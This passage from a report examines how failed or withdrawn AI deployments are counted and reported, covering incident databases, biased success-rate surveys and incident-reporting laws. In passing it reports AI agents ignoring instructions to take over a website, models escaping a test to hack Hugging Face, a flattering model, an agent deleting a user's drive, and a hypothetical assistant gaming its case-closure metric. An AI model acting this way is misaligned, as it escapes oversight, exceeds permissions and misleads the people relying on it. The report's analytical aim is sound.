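An incident database could easily miss a system that is withdrawn without a victim or scandal prompting the decision. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried out a system for predicting burglaries and other crimes, invited outsiders to evaluate it, and used their evaluation in deciding to stop. In Australia, by contrast, the government spent nearly four years using an automated system to recover benefit debts, despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. It wrongly pursued thousands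 of people, so the system had many more chances to enter a database.

### Withdrawal among the responses to incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure how often owners restrict or withdraw a system after an incident. The study covered 9,705 entries from the three databases and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to read one news article for each entry and list the actions that anyone had taken in response. The model found no response in 2,803 articles. For nearly all the rest, it then chose up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response.

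Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries had a label for restricting or withdrawing a system, which is roughly 14% to 18% of all 9,705 entries. Investigations were more common, at 30% to 43% of the classified entries, and explicit denials were rare, at 3% to 4%.

The figure is several times higher than Chappidi and Singh's 4.3%, mainly because the category is so broad. It includes removing one feature, pausing a launch, limiting a product to certain regions and merely announcing such a step. It also includes temporary shutdowns, such as when OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority and switched it back on that spring. Chappidi and Singh would have rejected that case because OpenAI reinstated the system.

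The study probably also missed many permanent withdrawals, because it generally used the first article linked to each incident. The first investigation of New York's business chatbot, for example, appeared almost two years before the city removed the chatbot. An owner's decision is much more likely to appear in the first article if it comes within days, as OpenAI's did with the flattering GPT-4o.

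### Labels from a language model

To check the model's labels, two people independently labelled 300 entries. Popchanovska and colleagues measured agreement between each pair of labellers by dividing the number of labels both used by the number either used. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people, 0.76 between the model and one person, and 0.81 between the model and the other. The model seems to apply the labels about as consistently as a person would.

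But the people read GPT-5-mini's list of actions, not the original article, so they couldn't notice a withdrawal that the model had left out. Both they and the model had only the names of the labels, without the definitions, so they could all agree on a label that didn't fit its definition.

In a separate check, another language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, compared the model's statements with the sources for 100 articles. The check found that 87% of the statements were faithful and that most of the others had dropped a qualification such as "reportedly". Dropping a qualification can make a company's plan to withdraw a product look like an actual withdrawal.

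The researchers also traced 17 entries in detail and found that some labels were wrong. The owner of the technology site CNET had paused its AI-written articles, but neither of the two entries about CNET had the label for restrictions. An entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer had that label because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news summary tool.

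Nobody has shown that such mistakes cancel out over thousands of entries. The labels are accurate enough to show that investigations are a more common response than denials in the press, but not whether owners withdrew 15% or 25% of the systems. Anyone studying withdrawals should use the labels to find possible cases and then read the articles.

### Using the databases well

One reliable entry is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, even if the rest of the database is unrepresentative. The databases are also useful for finding different kinds of failure. Johnson and colleagues kept adding campaigns until they stopped finding new kinds of events, which is a sensible way to use a collection that isn't a random sample.

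Entries often also describe how a failure happened. In one case that Jiao and colleagues discuss, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. No step required a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response. Even without access to the detector, a reader can see that a fairly ordinary error became dangerous because of how the school and the police responded to it.

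The underlying cause is usually harder to determine. Readers can't tell from the article why the detector reported a gun. Whether to blame the model, the school or the lack of rules is also partly a matter of judgement. Jiao and colleagues had two people independently classify the main failure in 150 incidents. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional. Distinguishing a wrong goal from an unreliable system would probably be harder still, because it requires knowing what the owner wanted.

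For estimating rates and trends, an incident database can supply at most a minimum count of harms, once someone has removed the duplicates. The other data needed must come from elsewhere and often don't exist. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the available data were too poor to establish whether the risk was rising or falling.

The rate of withdrawal after reported incidents would be easier to estimate. Researchers could draw a few hundred old entries at random and check whether each system is still running. This would still leave out failures that never reached the press, but unlike a search for words like "scrapped", it would show how many systems were checked and how many of them had shut down.

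## Why reported success rates mislead

Incident databases leave out the AI systems that caused no trouble. Company announcements and case studies rarely mention the projects that organisations dropped, because organisations prefer to publicise the ones that worked. A success or failure rate calculated from either source can be badly wrong even if every report is accurate.

### Missing aircraft and missing reports

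The best-known example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the version told by the maths magazine Plus, bombers were returning with most of their damage on the wings and tail. The statistician Abraham Wald argued for reinforcing the parts where these planes had no holes, instead of the wings and tail, because bombers hit in those parts had crashed.

Suppose 100 aircraft take one hit in the wing and 100 take one in the engine. If 95 of the first group and 40 of the second return, mechanics will count more than twice as many wing hits as engine hits. But engine hits brought down 60% of the aircraft they struck, and wing hits only 5%.

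The American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* treats the anecdote as a legend that grew up around real work. The web designer Cameron Moll, not Wald, drew the famous picture of a bomber covered in red dots around 2005, as Liu (2025) found in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*. Wald wrote a series of technical memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). Nobody had formally published them before, though analysts had already applied his method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

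Publication bias is related to survivorship bias but has a different cause. In survivorship bias, cases disappear from view because they failed. In publication bias, the case and its records still exist, but whether anyone publishes them depends on the result. For example, if a company that sells scheduling software to hospitals lists only its current customers, the list has survivorship bias because it leaves out every hospital that cancelled. If the company then writes case studies about its three happiest customers, it adds publication bias.

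An air force at least knows how many aircraft took off. Nobody has a similar count of AI pilots.

### What selective reporting does to a success rate

Suppose organisations run 200 AI pilots, of which 60 succeed and 140 fail. They publish reports on half of the successes but only 5% of the failures. Readers see 30 successes and 7 failures, and conclude that 81% of pilots succeed, when the true rate is 30%.

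The error depends on how much likelier a success is to get a report than a failure:

| Share of failures reported | Successes reported | Failures reported | Apparent success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| 25% | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| 50% | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The true ratio of successes to failures is 60 to 140, or 0.43. Successes are ten times as likely to be reported, so the ratio among reported cases is ten times as high, or 4.3. Collecting more reports doesn't help if successes are still ten times as likely to be reported. If organisations reported every success and 10% of failures, readers would have twice as many cases and would still calculate a success rate of 81%.

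A collection made only of failures has the opposite fault. Its success rate is zero by construction, which is easy to see, but it can also mislead people about causes. Suppose 105 of the 140 failed pilots (75%) used a model bought from an outside supplier. Someone who studied only failures might well advise organisations to build their own. But if 54 of the 60 successful pilots (90%) also used a bought model, that advice would be backwards, because bought models would have succeeded in 54 of 159 pilots (34%) and models built in-house in only 6 of 41 (15%).

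### Amazon's hiring tool

Some failures go unreported until an insider talks. The Reuters investigation *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, October 2018) revealed a project that Amazon had already dropped. Five people familiar with the project described what had happened.

An Amazon team began building programs in 2014 to review job applicants' CVs and give each candidate one to five stars. The programs learned from CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The programs marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed".

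Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral, but this couldn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Similarly, when Amsterdam's team corrected its fraud model for nationality bias, a different bias appeared.

The star ratings were supposed to identify talented people, but the programs could only learn patterns common to the old CVs of Amazon's past applicants and recruits. This looks like a specification failure with a proxy target. But Dastin's sources also said that the tool returned results almost at random, which is unreliability. Both can be true, because a tool can be useless at recognising good engineers and still consistently penalise one word.

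It's unclear how much bias against women contributed to Amazon's decision to abandon its AI hiring tool. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes the decision to the company's inability to rule out further discrimination, but the tool's near-random results would have been enough reason to end the project even if it had treated women fairly.

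Accounts also differ on when Amazon abandoned the tool. Privacy International says it was by early 2017, while TechTarget's *AI deployments gone wrong* gives 2018, when the public found out. The earlier date seems right, so the failure would have stayed hidden for well over a year.

Accounts differ on whether this was a deployment at all. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone. Nobody outside the company knows how many real applicants the tool scored, how heavily it penalized the word "women's", or whether anyone was denied an interview because of it. It is also unknown how many other employers have quietly dropped a similar tool.

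### The British welfare department's prototypes

Records requests uncovered a second set of abandoned projects. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had dropped several AI projects. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, puts the number at half a dozen or more, including tools for staff training, jobcentres and disability payments.

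Only two months earlier, the department had presented three projects as examples of how AI could support its staff. Aigent summarised evidence for the letters that explain decisions on a disability benefit. A-cubed gave jobcentre staff quick access to advice on helping people towards work. Whitemail scanned letters from benefit claimants to identify vulnerable people. By January, freedom of information requests had revealed that the first two had ended. Anyone who relied on what the department chose to announce would have counted three promising tools instead of one.

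*DWP AI* (Dent, 2025) describes the replies Anna Dent received to her own requests. The original plan for A-cubed was to use claimants' correspondence as well as official guidance. The department left the correspondence out of the trial and told staff not to enter anything that could identify a person, but it didn't explain why. Staff used the tool at only a few test sites, and some of the lessons went into a successor called DWP Ask. Dent learned little about Aigent except that its training data had been "redacted data previously used in Health".

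None of this shows how the tools behaved. A government spokesperson told Toth that proofs of concept are "deliberately short" and that not all of them should become long-term projects. That policy is reasonable, and if it explains these endings, some of them may not be failures. Dent welcomes the halting of tools that "do not perform as desired", but we can only guess that these tools performed poorly, because the department hasn't published test results. It is also unclear how many prototypes the department had started, so the six that ended could be most of them or a small fraction.

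Whitemail's continued use is equally weak evidence that it works. If the tool overlooks a letter from someone in distress, the letter may go into the ordinary post, and nobody will record an error. Dent asked the department whether it was confident that the tool found everyone it should.

### Four popular failure figures

Surveys could in principle avoid the reporting problem by asking organisations directly, including those that never publish anything. Four figures dominate public discussion.

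S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) includes the survey question that produced the 42% figure for companies that dropped most of their AI initiatives. The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Writers usually attribute the 80% figure to RAND, an American research organisation. The advisory company Gartner has issued several forecasts, and APMdigest's *30% of GenAI Projects Will Be Abandoned After Proof of Concept* reports the most quoted one.

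| Figure | Basis | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P Global, 42% | 1,006 professionals surveyed in October and November 2024 | The company drops most of its AI proofs of concept before production |
| MIT NANDA, 95% | 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of over 300 public initiatives, January to June 2025 | The organisation has no specialised AI tool with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit |
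| RAND, 80% | Other people's estimates | Depends on the estimate |
| Gartner, 30% | Forecast | The organisation abandons the project after a proof of concept by the end of 2025 |

S&P Global's survey asked people what percentage of their organisation's proof-of-concept AI projects, to the best of their knowledge, were abandoned before production. The average answer was 46%, and 42% of companies had abandoned most of theirs. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Кладовище проектів штучного інтелекту поступово збільшується*, misreports the 42% as the share of all AI initiatives that were abandoned. This Week Health's *AI Project Failures Surge to 42% as Companies Struggle to Scale* misreports it as the share of companies expected to abandon their AI initiatives altogether.

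Lazzaro (2025), in *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*, also misdates the figures, describing a jump from 17% in 2024 to 42% "so far this year". S&P Global finished the earlier survey in December 2023 and the later one in November 2024, so neither covers 2025. S&P Global's own wording varies too. Its May 2025 summary describes the 46% as projects scrapped between proof of concept and "broad adoption", which is a later stage than production. Under that wording, a tool that one department uses every day could count as scrapped.

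The underlying change may also have been smaller than the jump from 17% to 42% suggests. If 100 companies each dropped 48% of their projects one year and 52% the next, the share of companies dropping most of their projects would go from 0% to 100%, though each company's rate had risen by only four percentage points.

The question's main weakness is that it treats stopping a project as failure. A proof of concept tests whether an idea is worth pursuing, so a company that tries 20 cheap ideas and keeps five may be managing its money well. Each answer is also one employee's estimate of something that many companies probably don't track.

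Unlike a collection of failures, the survey lets researchers compare companies that drop many projects with those that drop few. Among companies with below-average failure rates, 54% considered whether they had the necessary data when choosing projects, compared with 42% of the others. This kind of comparison is needed to find out whether checking for data prevents failure, though this one doesn't prove that it does.

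MIT NANDA's 95% failure rate counts every organisation that had not successfully implemented a specialised AI tool. Challapally and colleagues estimated that 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools for their business, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, points out that the 95% includes the 80% who never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that ran one, a quarter succeeded (5 out of 20).

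The quarter isn't a success rate for pilots either, because one organisation may run several. The researchers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many they had deployed at scale, but they say they lack precise data on the total number of initiatives. Fortune (2025), whose article made the report famous, nevertheless described the 5% as a share of pilot programmes. It also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, far more than the report gives.

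Some of the confusion begins in the report, which uses the 5% figure for four different things: organisations that get any return, pilots that earn millions, tools that reach production, and tools that users or executives said made a marked difference. Elsewhere, Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal ones about 33%. No mix of those two rates can average 5%, so "deployment" must mean something much weaker there.

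The sample is too small for a precise figure. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks likely, it represents two or three organisations. With three out of 52, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 16%. With three successes among ten organisations that ran pilots, the range is roughly 7% to 65%.

The researchers measured returns six months after a pilot, which they accept may be too soon for complex systems. TechTarget notes that some of the projects were still proofs of concept. Another problem with the review of 300 public initiatives is that organisations choose what to announce.

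Wiblin also objects that all four people behind the report were developing or selling AI agent technology, which the report recommends. That is a good reason to want the underlying data, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. His strongest conclusion, that we can't learn anything new about AI from the study either way, seems about right for the 95% figure. The interviews are still somewhat useful as descriptions of what executives complained about.

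RAND's researchers wrote that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects, according to IP Carrier's *More than 80% of AI Projects Fail, Rand Study Finds* (2024). That headline omits "by some estimates" and presents the figure as RAND's own finding. ITPro correctly describes the 80% as research that RAND cites. For its own study, RAND interviewed 65 AI experts about why projects fail.

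IP Carrier also mentions a rule of thumb that up to 70% of IT projects fail in some way. If 80% were double the usual rate, the usual rate would be about 40%. The numbers probably differ so much because "fail" could mean anything from cancelling a project to finishing it a month late.

The interviews are more informative than the 80% figure. In them, experts described organisations deploying models optimised for the wrong metric, which is a specification failure. But the experts were explaining only failures, so the interviews can't show whether successful projects had the same problem less often.

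In 2018 Gartner predicted that, through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that this prediction is the likely origin of the popular claim that 85% of AI projects fail. Of these figures, Gartner's comes closest to describing what AI systems do. But it was a prediction rather than a measurement, and a project can produce some erroneous outcomes and still be worth keeping.

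Gartner later predicted that organisations would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025, because of poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. Thinkpieces, a secondary source, reports that Gartner has since put the figure at 50% and expects organisations to cancel 40% of agent projects by 2027. Any higher number would seem to confirm a forecast of "at least 30%". Whether 50% is a real count depends on which projects Gartner included and how it established that they had ended.

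### Failing to make money is not misbehaving

All of these numbers except Gartner's 85% measure business results or decisions to stop. A tool that summarises contracts perfectly but saves nobody any time is a failure by MIT NANDA's definition. So is a tool that works well but that the company doesn't expect to profit from until next year.

A deployment can also be reported as a success while the system misbehaves. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, was succeeding by a commercial measure until users complained in public. If an insurer judges a claims assistant by how many cases it closes per day, and the assistant learns to close cases by discouraging people from appealing, an executive would report a marked and sustained gain in productivity. A survey that defines success by a measurable target will tend to count systems that exploit the target as successes, so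 these surveys may be worst at detecting the specification failures that matter most.

The surveys' questions about obstacles come somewhat closer to measuring how the models behaved. In S&P Global's survey, 29% of organisations named confidence in accuracy as a challenge, level with budgets and just ahead of staff resistance. Challapally and colleagues asked people to rate how often they met different barriers, and the quality of the model's output ranked second, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. Both results suggest that unreliability is a common complaint, but they don't show how often it ended a project, because people can worry about accuracy and still keep a tool, or cancel an accurate one to save money.

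UQ Business School's *Question the hype* attributes most failures to strategy and process rather than to the model's performance, which fits what practitioners told Chappidi and Singh about their abandoned projects. So a 42% or 80% failure rate, even if correct, would be weak evidence of how dangerous the systems were. In S&P Global's data, Amazon's hiring tool would appear only as a project dropped before production, indistinguishable from one that ran out of money.

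None of the published figures separates out systems that deceived users or exceeded their permissions. Survey respondents might not know about such behaviour anyway. It took Anthropic 72 days to find a false police tip in its own logs, and a manager filling in an online survey has probably not searched any logs.

### Starting with all the projects

An unbiased success rate requires a list of projects compiled before their results were known. The studies of recalled medical devices in 2025 and 2026 partly meet this requirement, because they start from the FDA's list of authorised products and include devices that never made the news. But that list doesn't include devices that companies abandoned before authorisation.

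Researchers can also follow projects from the inside. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes research that tracked AI projects within one fashion company from 2019 to 2023. Arvind Karunakaran, a Stanford engineering professor, suspects that much of the trouble starts in the early dealings between developers and other employees. Researchers present at that stage can record a project that is abandoned after two months and that nobody would later think to mention. But one fashion company's failure rate can't be applied to other companies, and a company that lets researchers in for four years may be unusually well run.

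Medicine has a broader method, in which researchers publicly register a trial before they enrol patients. The registration remains even if they never publish the results, so others can count the unpublished trials. This works only for formal trials, and neither Amazon's hiring tool nor the DWP's prototypes would have been in such a register.

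## How failed deployments could be reported systematically

The main AI incident laws require companies to report serious harm, so a company that abandons a system before it causes any usually doesn't have to report what it learned. Aviation, medicine and some governments already have practices that could make more of this evidence public.

### The duties in late 2026

The laws that matter most are the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The two state laws cover only developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

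| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Nothing required |
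| SB 53, as passed in 2025 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Much like California's | 72 hours | No individual reports |

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. Illinois has now passed a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

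In the EU, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Agarwal and Nene (2025) object in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that this threshold is too high. Harm from an AI that slowly degrades a phone network's service, or gives some customers worse service, might never reach it. California's triggers are even narrower. They include losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls when this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

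In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament (2026). Forkast gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and the reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little or nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

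Some countries also have nobody to receive the reports. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities in June 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that several still hadn't done so after the Omnibus. The Omnibus centralises part of the work. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will supervise systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and receive serious incident reports about them.

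### What the laws missed in 2026

Article 55 is already in force, but a 2026 incident showed how unclear its reporting threshold is. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website in May. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required one, because the site was a dormant wiki, nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI took days or months to file a report that is due "without undue delay".

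OpenAI filed no formal report about another event, the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI may have had a good reason to treat the two events differently, but the public can't see what it was.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, adds fixed deadlines, but none for an event like the wiki takeover. Hennis notes that the Code, unlike the AI Act, mentions near misses. A developer must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, but it doesn't have to report the near misses.

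California's AI safety law, SB 53, had a similar problem. It didn't cover an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it also published a voluntary reporting scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. In November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

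If the rules can miss events as dramatic as these, they are unlikely to cover deployments that end quietly. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model because it couldn't rule out discrimination, but possible discrimination isn't an established breach of anyone's rights. New York's chatbot gave illegal advice, but the city is not a frontier developer. Amazon says its hiring tool was never used to evaluate a candidate. Carmakers and medical device companies have their own reporting rules, but those are also triggered by a crash, a defect or an injury.

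A harm threshold makes sense for a regulator that has to decide what to investigate first, but it excludes too many cases if the goal is to learn why systems fail. An owner who abandons a deployment before it causes harm may have the same evidence as one who abandons it afterwards.

### Near misses, reported in confidence

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. Their company warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

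The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They remove names and other identifying details and add the report to a public database. The aviation regulator won't use the report as evidence against the person who sent it. If the regulator learns of a violation in some other way, it will generally waive the penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

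An AI version could work much the same way. An engineer whose agent nearly deleted a customer's records would write to a body that neither regulates AI nor sells it. The body would find out what happened, remove the names and publish an account that other developers could use. In *AI Debris*, a paper about what withdrawn AI systems leave behind, Frimpong (2026) argues that aviation reporting works only because of the legal protection. Without it, mostly the organisations with the least to hide would take part.

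Anonymity would be harder to protect in the AI industry than in aviation. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a detailed account of an agent's behaviour could identify the model. The body might have to hold some reports until several companies had reported similar problems, which would delay reports of rare failures more than common ones.

Individual employees would need protection too. SB 53 has whistleblower rules, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The rules now mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who happens to find a problem in an ordinary product could be left unprotected.

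Like the incident databases, a successful reporting scheme would still not measure how often deployments fail, because a rise in reports may only mean that people trust the scheme more.

### Registers that keep ended systems

A register of the systems an organisation uses looks like a record of success if the organisation deletes the entries for systems it has stopped using. The Dutch Algorithm Register avoids this by keeping old entries and marking them "Out of use". New York's yearly list still includes its chatbot, listed as decommissioned, and the US federal inventories of AI uses also have a status for retired ones.

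Keeping the entry isn't enough, though. Amsterdam's Smart Check has a page in the Dutch register with an end date of September 2023, about two months before the alderman told the council that the city had abandoned it. The start date is blank, and the description says the pilot ran from April to July 2023, which doesn't match the end date. The page gives no pilot results and no reason for ending the project. It still contains the city's original claims that the model is fairer and more effective than staff, although someone edited the page in September 2025, almost two years after the city abandoned the model.

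A few compulsory fields in a register of AI deployments would fix most of the gaps in reporting: the start and end dates, the result measured against the original aim, the reason for ending, and a link to any evaluation. The register should also keep earlier versions of each page, so that readers can compare what the owner promised with what it later reported.

### Registering pilots before they start

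A register of live systems misses any pilot that ends before someone lists it. Medical researchers register trials in advance, and owners of AI systems could do the same for pilots. Before the first real case, the owner would publish the pilot's purpose, its planned number of cases and length, what it will be compared with, and what result would count as success.

In Amsterdam, the city's final evaluation and the journalists' analysis disagree about whether the model beat the old method. There would have been much less to dispute if the city had committed in advance to one measure and one comparison group. It might also have noticed before starting that it had no parallel group.

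Registration also shows how many results are missing. Take the earlier example of 200 pilots, of which 60 succeed, but only 30 successes and 7 failures are publicly reported. Readers who see only those reports would calculate a success rate of 81%. A register would show them that 163 results are missing, so the true rate could be anywhere from 15% (if all of these failed) to 96.5% (if all succeeded). That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but an auditor can narrow it by sampling from the list of missing pilots. Suppose the auditor picks 40 of the 163 at random, phones to ask what happened and finds seven successes. Scaled up, that is about 29 successes among the missing pilots and 59 overall, close to the actual 60. The estimated success rate is then roughly 30%, with a plausible range of about 22% to 41%.

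The EU AI Act requires a mostly private form of such reporting. A company that tests certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them must register the test and tell the authorities its outcome or if the test stops early. By default, only the authorities can see the entry.

Registering every test would be impractical, because a large company may try hundreds of small changes on its users every week. A workable rule might cover only pilots that affect someone's benefits, job, health or legal position, or that let an agent act outside the owner's systems. Owners would have some incentive to call a pilot an "experiment" or a "soft launch" to avoid registering it, so the rule should depend on whether the system handles real cases.

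### A report when a system closes

Frimpong calls what remains after a withdrawal "AI debris." A risk score may stay in someone's file and influence a caseworker years later. Staff may have lost the skill to do the job without the software, or the office may still follow a procedure designed around it. People the system harmed may never have received compensation. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had been paid.

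He proposes a protocol with 13 steps. The owner first records what triggered the withdrawal and who authorised it, to prevent what he calls "silent abandonment". Next, the owner preserves the outputs, decision logs and data, documents what the system was for and how staff really used it, and reviews incidents and near misses. The next four steps look for debris in the data, procedures, staff skills, and public trust and fairness. The owner then gives affected people a way to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for any remaining risk, makes corrections, informs the public and archives the lessons. Each step lists evidence an auditor could ask for, such as a near-miss log or a comparison of written procedures before and after.

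Frimpong acknowledges that this plan is weak because organisations would have to produce the evidence most likely to be used against them, and the first to do so would be at a disadvantage to its competitors. He therefore expects it to work only if regulators or large customers require it, for example in their contracts. A hospital could refuse to buy a diagnostic program unless the supplier agreed to write a closing report.

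Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works in practice, and following it would be a heavy burden for the owner of a small tool. Surprisingly, no step explicitly requires the owner to state how many decisions the system made, although an auditor could count them if the preserved logs were complete.

### Company filings to investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must already disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings are public and regular, and misleading statements can lead to lawsuits. There is some precedent for this improving safety: injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to a study cited in Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*

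Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well such filings cover AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from the three large databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two language models sorted the incidents and the passages about AI risk into 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

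| Was the type of risk disclosed? | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

In their filings, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. The researchers conclude that companies disclose the risks they face and mostly leave out harms that cost them nothing.

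The 67% overstates the companies' foresight, because a general warning that AI may produce errors counts as disclosure. The researchers shuffled the risk types at random among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance, the companies would have disclosed 54% of the system failures in advance, compared with the actual 62%, so most of the apparent foresight seems to come from naming many risks. The omission of harms to society is real, since the companies disclosed only 1% of them when chance would have given 29%.

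Filings are even worse at describing particular events. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). The share of risk types never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but that may largely reflect longer lists of general warnings.

The study didn't look at withdrawals, but the same materiality test determines whether a company must disclose them. A large company can close a failed AI product without affecting its share price, and would then have no reason to tell investors. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the US regulator. Filings might add a useful detail about a major closure, but they can't replace a closing report.

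### What an investigator needs when an agent fails

A closing report should explain what went wrong, which for an agent requires more than a transcript. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries, and divides causes into three groups. System factors come from development, such as training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools and the information available. "Cognitive errors" are faults in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted, though the term describes behaviour and doesn't assume a humanlike mind. One event can have causes in all three groups.

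The case in which a user asked Google's coding agent to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the drive, shows why investigators need several kinds of record:

| Possible cause | Record that could test it | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instructions were wrong or ambiguous | The user's full request and the standing instructions | Specification failure |
| The surrounding software passed on the wrong folder | Logs of what each component sent and received | Unreliability |
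| The model misread the folder's name | The model's written reasoning and the exact command | Unreliability |
| The model recognised that the command went too far and ran it anyway | Its reasoning, plus reruns with the same model version | Misaligned behaviour |

The investigator would also want to know what permissions the tool had. Whatever the cause, the damage would have been smaller if the agent had been able to delete only the cache.

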